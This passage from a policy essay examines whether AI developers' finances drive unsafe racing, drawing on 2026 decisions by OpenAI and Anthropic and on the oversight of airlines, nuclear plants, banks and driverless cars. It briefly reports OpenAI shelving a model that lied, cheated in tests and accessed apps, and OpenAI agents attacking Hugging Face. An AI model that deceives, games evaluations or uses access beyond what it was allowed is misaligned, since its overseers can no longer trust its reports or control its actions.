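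OpenAI probably gave up little by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, though. It had plenty of other new models to sell, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, was out by the end of November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two for something better.

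Customers would also have noticed the faults, so even a company that cared only about sales might have shelved the model. The August pause is better evidence of a willingness to pay for safety, because customers never see how closely a developer watches a model in training. But it followed an embarrassing break-in, much as Uber's reforms followed a death.

A shortage of computing may also have made restraint cheaper. By September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Computers that aren't training a new model can often serve paying customers instead, so a pause in training can partly pay for itself. A company that is turning customers away also gains less from launching another popular product.

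### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks worse. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was evidently not concerned enough to delay his company's stock market listing.

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, didn't suggest that the company would slow down alone. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of Amodei's plan had to apply to the whole industry. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports a similar statement, apparently from Anthropic, that one developer pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is".

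On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company has also paused some model launches, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

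The November decision contradicts Mowshowitz's reading if he meant that Anthropic would accept no delay unless its rivals delayed too. But his reading still looks right if he meant that Anthropic wouldn't try to slow all frontier AI development on its own. Anthropic postponed one stage of one model and continued its research, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

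Outsiders can't easily tell how real the delay is. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and was calling the usual gap before the next one a pause. Another thought someone inside would expose such a trick. Anthropic is now a listed company, so shareholders could also sue if it misled them about something this important. METR's evaluators, who have access like an employee's, could probably settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

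Even if the delay is entirely real, people disagree about how much it mattered. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because researchers keep finding improvements during the delay and can apply them when training starts.

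The 14-day wait would do more, because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

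Lifland's group wants developers to pause as soon as possible, so it is inclined to find small steps inadequate. Its estimates also depend on a model of how AI speeds up AI research, which nobody understands well. Amodei has the opposite bias because he is describing his own company's sacrifice.

They could both be roughly right, because a delay can cost a company a lot in sales while gaining the world little time. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise that by a fifth and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses about $1.6 billion in sales. That is a lot of money for 2 or 3 days, although the delay may also leave the model better protected from theft, a benefit that can't be measured in days. The lost sales are also less than 1% of the money Anthropic had after its listing.

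Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. ABC News doesn't say why the shares rose, and a one-day rise can have many causes. But a rise that large would be surprising if investors had thought the delay seriously threatened Anthropic's position.

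Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or much of its lead, at many points to stick to its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes has. He thinks that at other times it hasn't, or that circumstances forced its decision in ways that weren't obvious.

### Did money make restraint possible?

OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter when it put its largest training run on hold and then shelved a nearly finished model. One could take these decisions as proof that losses don't force a developer to hurry. They do rule out the strongest version of the worry, that a company with such losses can't afford to wait.

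But OpenAI's investors had committed $122 billion earlier in the year. At its recent rate of loss, waiting six weeks would use about $5 billion, or 4% of that sum. If OpenAI had only $10 billion left and no one willing to invest more, the same wait would use half its money. No leading AI developer has yet had to choose between a safety test and survival, so we can't infer from the decisions of 2026 what one would do.

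Ample funding isn't enough to make a developer careful, though. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all rushed a launch or weakened a safety promise within weeks of a huge funding round. Money may have helped companies afford restraint in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the same companies were less patient a year earlier, when they were also well funded.

Outside pressure explains the change better. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July, employees resigned, and former researchers issued warnings that spread widely. The day before AI executives were due to meet the president, OpenAI announced it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Launching a deceptive model that week would have risked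 much more than a few weeks of sales.

Rivals were slowing down too, which reduces how much ground each of them loses by waiting. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about as much as Anthropic later chose to slow itself. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. All this is what one would expect if racing matters more than cash. However, both companies are describing their own motives, and it is convenient for any company to believe that its rivals forced its decisions.

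Developers announce their own restraint, while the reports of rushed testing came from anonymous sources. The record may therefore also omit rushed tests in 2026 that nobody has leaked and cautious decisions in 2025 that nobody thought worth announcing.

### What a funding drought would add

A sudden loss of confidence among investors would be a much better test, as the 2007 credit freeze was for factories. OpenAI needs new money to cover its losses and Google doesn't, so researchers could compare how each company's precautions changed. The most useful figures would be the days of testing before each release, the share of computing used for monitoring, and the number of models that go on sale despite failing a test.

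If OpenAI cut its testing and Google didn't, the likely reason would be a shortage of money, but competition would be a better explanation if both did. If OpenAI kept paying for its extra monitoring with only a few months of cash left, that would be far stronger evidence than anything it did in 2026 that losses don't force a company to rush.

The comparison would be imperfect. A funding drought would probably slow several developers at once, which would reduce some of the competitive pressure just as money became scarce. OpenAI might also respond by training fewer models instead of testing them less, as distressed banks did by making fewer loans. Researchers would need figures from before and during the drought, and developers don't routinely publish how long they test each model or how many they hold back.

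## Should regulators watch a company's finances as a safety signal?

Researchers would learn a lot from a funding drought, but regulators would rather act before one happens. To act early, American aviation regulators have for decades checked whether airlines can pay their bills, and their guidance calls for closer inspection of those that can't. Their record suggests that financial trouble is reasonable grounds for inspecting a company more closely but a poor predictor of which company will have the next accident. Rules that apply to all companies, regardless of their finances, probably matter more.

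### How American regulators check an airline's money

An American airline needs permission from two agencies before it can fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks that it can operate safely, while the Department of Transportation checks its managers' experience, its finances and its record of obeying the law. The rules in the department's *U.S. Air Carriers* require someone outside the company to verify that it has raised the money it needs. Groff's (2008) staff report for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, puts the minimum at the costs before the first flight plus a quarter of the first year's operating costs. An airline that expects to spend $5 million getting ready and $80 million in its first year would need $25 million.

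The department can also limit how many aircraft a new airline flies, and the airline has to show that it is still fit before exceeding that limit. If the airline files for bankruptcy protection, it has to tell the department promptly. These rules target companies that can't afford precautions, or that might take risks because they are nearly out of money.

The FAA uses financial information to decide whom to inspect. In the 1980s, members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether passengers could have a published safety measure for each airline. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988) concluded that nobody could yet produce one. Accidents were too rare, and studies were evenly split on whether finances and safety were linked. The data were also poor, and only 59 of the 303 airlines in a large 1984 inspection programme had financial figures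 for the right period.

GAO still thought finances could help the FAA choose where to send inspectors. It listed finances among its "risk precursors", along with rapid expansion, heavy use of outside contractors, weak internal audits and high turnover of key staff.

Inspectors often reacted late to airlines' financial trouble. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005), an audit of the FAA, covered five large airlines that had made record losses and were cutting costs in similar ways. Inspectors had stepped up their checks only at the three in or near bankruptcy. The FAA's database did not list one airline as bankrupt for six of the seven months it was in bankruptcy.

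Growth was easier to overlook as a risk than losses were. One low-cost airline increased its flights by 59% in three years while cutting its mechanics by 14%, and the FAA didn't treat the combination as a risk. Inspectors also had too little time. In one year, they didn't complete 938 of 3,541 planned inspections at the five large airlines, and more than half of the missed inspections were in areas where they had already identified a risk. Inspectors at five airlines were reluctant to record new risks because doing so would create more inspections than they could finish.

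Six months after the audit, a wing came off a seaplane belonging to Chalk's Ocean Airways, a small Florida airline, and all 20 people on board died. The NTSB blamed Chalk's poor maintenance and the FAA's failure to correct it. Groff reports that an analyst at the Department of Transportation had already learned that Chalk's kept cancelling flights for maintenance. The analyst asked the FAA's inspector about it, then put off a decision, partly because another company might soon buy the airline. The FAA never changed its inspections, although its own guidance suggested that it should have, given the airline's finances and staff turnover.

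In 2006 the FAA gave inspectors a tool for scoring airlines' finances. An airline scores badly if it has put off spending on things such as training, sold assets such as spare parts, or lost valuable suppliers. If the total is low enough, the inspector must review the airline's risks. The score is more useful than a credit rating because it reflects what an airline does when money is short. But a later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that inspectors hesitated to use the tool because they lacked the knowledge to judge an airline's accounts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one regional airline's bankruptcy caught an FAA office "off guard".

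The FAA had also once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers", but gave up because it couldn't defend the ratings. Groff describes research by Noronha and Singal in which a one-letter difference in an airline's bond rating went with a difference of about 10% in its accident and incident risk. To see why such ratings are hard to defend, suppose 20 of 100 airlines are in financial trouble, and that each healthy airline has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and each troubled one 11%. The healthy airlines would average 8 incidents a year in total, and the troubled ones 2.2. A regulator who watched only the troubled airlines would cover 20% of the airlines and 22% of the incidents, which is hardly better than picking airlines at random. Even if financial trouble doubled the risk, the troubled airlines would account for only a third of the incidents.

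The link between finances and safety may be stronger than it appears in the data. If inspectors visit struggling airlines more often and get problems fixed, those airlines will have no more accidents than the others. Their finances will then look useless as a warning, even though they prompted the inspections that prevented accidents. Rose suggested that FAA scrutiny might explain why she found a weaker link at larger airlines.

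### Making companies prove they can pay

A judgment-proof company neglects a danger because it could never pay for the harm. Closer inspection does little to change this. The usual remedy is to require the company to buy insurance or post a bond before it starts operating.

In the milestone example, skipping a safety test was worth $190 million to the start-up's owners, and the extra accident risk cost them at most $100 million. If the law made the start-up insure the full $5 billion of possible harm, an insurer that knew about the skipped test would add 5% of that, or $250 million, to the premium. This is more than the owners would gain by skipping the test, so the start-up would run it.

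This depends on the insurer seeing the skipped test. Otherwise, the premium stays the same and the insurer pays for any accident, so the owners have even less to lose than without insurance. A deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays, wouldn't solve this. The start-up is worth 2,000 at most, so the largest deductible it could pay would add an expected cost of only 100. If a higher premium is the only penalty, the insurer has to catch a skipped test more than 76% of the time (190 ÷ 250). Boiler insurers have sent their own inspectors since the nineteenth century, but an insurer of AI developers would need access to unreleased models and test records, which few outsiders have ever had.

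Nuclear power is the closest precedent for very large harms. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American nuclear plant has to carry private insurance, set at $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about costs above that. Sharing the costs gives each operator a reason to care how well the others run their plants. American rules have also long required all operators to set money aside for dismantling their plants, and those that aren't regulated utilities to show that they can pay to run them.

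Even $16 billion would not cover the worst case. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus of a similar gap, in which a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any one insurer, and possibly for all insurers together. The history of nuclear insurance makes this warning believable, even though lawyers fill a prospectus with warnings to protect the company from lawsuits.

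Compulsory insurance could still help, even if it doesn't cover all the harm, as long as skipping the test raises the premium by more than the company gains from skipping it. In the example, cover of 4,000 would add 200 to the premium if the start-up skipped the test. That is enough to make it run the test, even if an accident could cost other people 50,000. There would be fewer victims, though most of their losses would go unpaid. But a leading AI developer may have far more than $190 million to gain from reaching a milestone sooner, so the cover would have to be far larger. Insurance also wouldn't work for harm so great that nobody is left to claim.

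### Capital and orderly failure

Bank regulators rely more on capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and that absorbs losses first. The more of their own money the owners stand to lose, the less they gain by shifting risk onto lenders. International rules set a minimum of 4.5% of a bank's assets, adjusted for their riskiness, plus a buffer of 2.5%. American regulators must also restrict a bank's growth and dividends as its capital falls. Once it drops to 2% of total assets, they generally have 90 days to close the bank or justify doing something else. This is meant to make them step in before the owners have nothing left to lose and start gambling. How much difference these rules make is uncertain, since troubled American banks cut back to a similar extent in two periods with very different regulations.

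Unlike insurance, a capital requirement works even if nobody can see that the start-up skipped the test. If the start-up had to keep 4,000 in a reserve that accident victims could claim, the extra risk from skipping the test would cost its owners at least 200, so they would run the test out of self-interest. But 4,000 is twice what the start-up will be worth if everything goes well. Hardly anyone would put up that much, so the rule would amount to a ban.

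Large banks must also plan how they could fail without causing other firms to fail. Synapse had no workable plan, and its customers lost access to their money. An AI developer would have to plan what happens to its model weights, which a bankruptcy court might otherwise sell to the highest bidder, and who would pay the security staff in the meantime. Such a plan would cost less than a capital reserve, and it would matter most for a company like OpenAI that relies on new investment.

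### Putting the test before the milestone

Drug regulators instead stop a company from reaching the milestone until it has done the required test. Racing also does less damage under such a rule, because rivals have to wait too.

California applies a version of this to driverless cars. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to offer the cars to the public, and a separate agency licenses paid rides. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million for injuries or damage. Waymo can easily afford that sum, but losing permits is a serious setback, as it was for Cruise.

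A permit system works only if somebody knows how to test for safety. Regulators can count how many patients recover or how often a car crashes, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI model will behave well once it is more capable than the people testing it. Some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, arise before a model is sold, so an AI permit would also have to cover training and internal use. The American government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 was roughly an informal permit, with no published standard for the company to meet.

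### What the law asks of AI developers

Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure instead. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so the main American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

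| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Framework goes to regulators under a voluntary code |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to regulators and business customers |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No, though the code calls for outside testing in many cases |
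| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Proof of insurance or solvency | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of late changes to the bill. The law leaves out the annual outside audits that an earlier bill would have required, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Illinois has since passed a law that requires independent audits.

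In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The voluntary code that accompanies the act has the closest provision to a financial check. Companies that sign it promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power. This promise covers how a developer divides its budget but doesn't address whether the developer is about to run out of money.

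No law in the three places tests whether a developer is short of cash or could pay for the harm it might do. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't require a developer to show that it could pay even a fraction of that. The fines change little, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. In the milestone example, a fine of 1 or even 3 would barely offset a gain of 190.

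The revenue threshold measures size, and it can miss the companies that depend most on a future capability. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without having sold a product. Such a company would not have to publish a safety framework in California or New York, however much computing it used. Supporters of SB 53 wanted to spare small companies, and a California Legislature analysis describes the bill's targets as "well-resourced". A threshold based on money raised or spent would also spare small companies, but it would cover a rich company that has no customers yet.

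New York may eventually go further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives some of the enforcement to a new office at the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will have to tell the office who owns them and pay its running costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the office can also add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use that power to ask developers about their cash, and the department's other staff, unlike the FAA's inspectors, would know how to interpret the answer.

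In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the state approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence, and the government checks it. They accept that California needs better outside testing and fuller reports of serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has since joined OpenAI.) Disclosure helps when customers and investors can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, but by itself it doesn't give a company that is behind in a race more time.

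Congress could also override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

### Would a financial test have caught the failures?

A warning system should flag the companies that go on to cause harm and leave most of the others alone. The table applies three possible tests to five well-known companies, using what a regulator could have known at the time.

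| Company | Making a loss? | Short of cash? | Depends mostly on an undelivered capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit, early 2018 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Cruise, 2023 | Flagged, but its parent GM isn't | Not flagged | Flagged, but GM isn't |
| Boeing, before the 737 MAX crashes | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Tesla, 2026 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Probably flagged |
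| OpenAI, 2026 | Flagged | Not flagged | Probably flagged |

Cash shortages have the strongest evidence as a cause of accidents, but watching for them would not have flagged any of the five cases. Uber's accounts wouldn't have shown a regulator that the managers of its self-driving unit feared it would be shut down.

A test for losses is better at flagging Uber and Cruise, but only because nearly every self-driving programme was losing money. It would also have flagged Waymo and most of the other developers testing in California. Among AI developers, it would flag OpenAI, which came second in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but not Google, which came third.

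Boeing is the worst case of a safety problem that financial monitoring would have missed. In 2018 it made a net profit of $10.5 billion, and its operations brought in more than $15 billion in cash. One of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia that October, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

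Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model that burned less fuel. It promised airlines that pilots who flew older 737s wouldn't need simulator training, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they needed it after all. Describing MCAS fully to regulators and pilots might have put that promise at risk. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that pressure to catch up with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing was much like the rich incumbent in the milestone example, which skips the test because so much depends on the deadline.

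The MAX also shows how approval before sale can fail. The FAA certified the plane, relying on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the agency about MCAS. The FAA might have gotten more warning by asking Boeing about deadlines, rivals and promises to customers than by reading its accounts, but only if Boeing had answered honestly.

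### Objections to watching the money

Rules about ability to pay favour incumbents. Google could easily post a bond of $4 billion, while a start-up with a safer product might have to give up. Regulators can soften this by matching the requirement to the harm a company could cause now. A developer testing ten cars can't cause as much harm as one running 10,000, so it could start with a small bond and add to it as it grows. New American airlines face a financial test and limits on their fleets, and many have still entered the market. The problem is harder with the most powerful AI models, because a small company might train one that could do as much damage as Google's.

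A public warning can also cause the trouble it describes. If the FAA called an airline distressed, passengers would book elsewhere and lenders would charge more, leaving less money for maintenance. Heavy fines on a struggling company could have the same effect. The regulator can avoid most of this by keeping its list confidential and responding with more inspections. An inspection only takes up some staff time at a careful company, so false alarms do less harm than if each one led to a fine or a ban. They still take up inspectors' time, and the FAA never had enough inspectors.

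Companies will also try to look healthier than they are. A developer that fails a test based on net income can point to adjusted income, as Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 show. A parent company can put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Cash is harder to disguise than profit, though a company can borrow just before the reporting date. Regulators can ask for monthly figures and require a rich parent to guarantee its subsidiary's debts to accident victims.

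Gaming a safety measure can do more harm than gaming a financial one. GAO considered comparing airlines by how many flights they delayed for mechanical faults, but pointed out that an airline might then take off without fixing the fault. Partly for this reason, the Department of Transportation decided not to require airlines to publish those figures. AI developers could similarly leave incidents unreported if regulators penalised them for every one they reported.

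The most useful financial questions for AI developers are about time pressure. New York's new office could ask each large developer how many months of cash it has, which payments it can't cancel, and whether any contract or funding deal depends on releasing a model by a certain date. It could then compare the answers with how many days the developer spent testing each model. A company would have to tell the office promptly if its cash fell below, say, a year's spending, as an airline notifies its regulator when it files for bankruptcy protection. Even a profitable company would have to report cutting its testing time in half before a launch.
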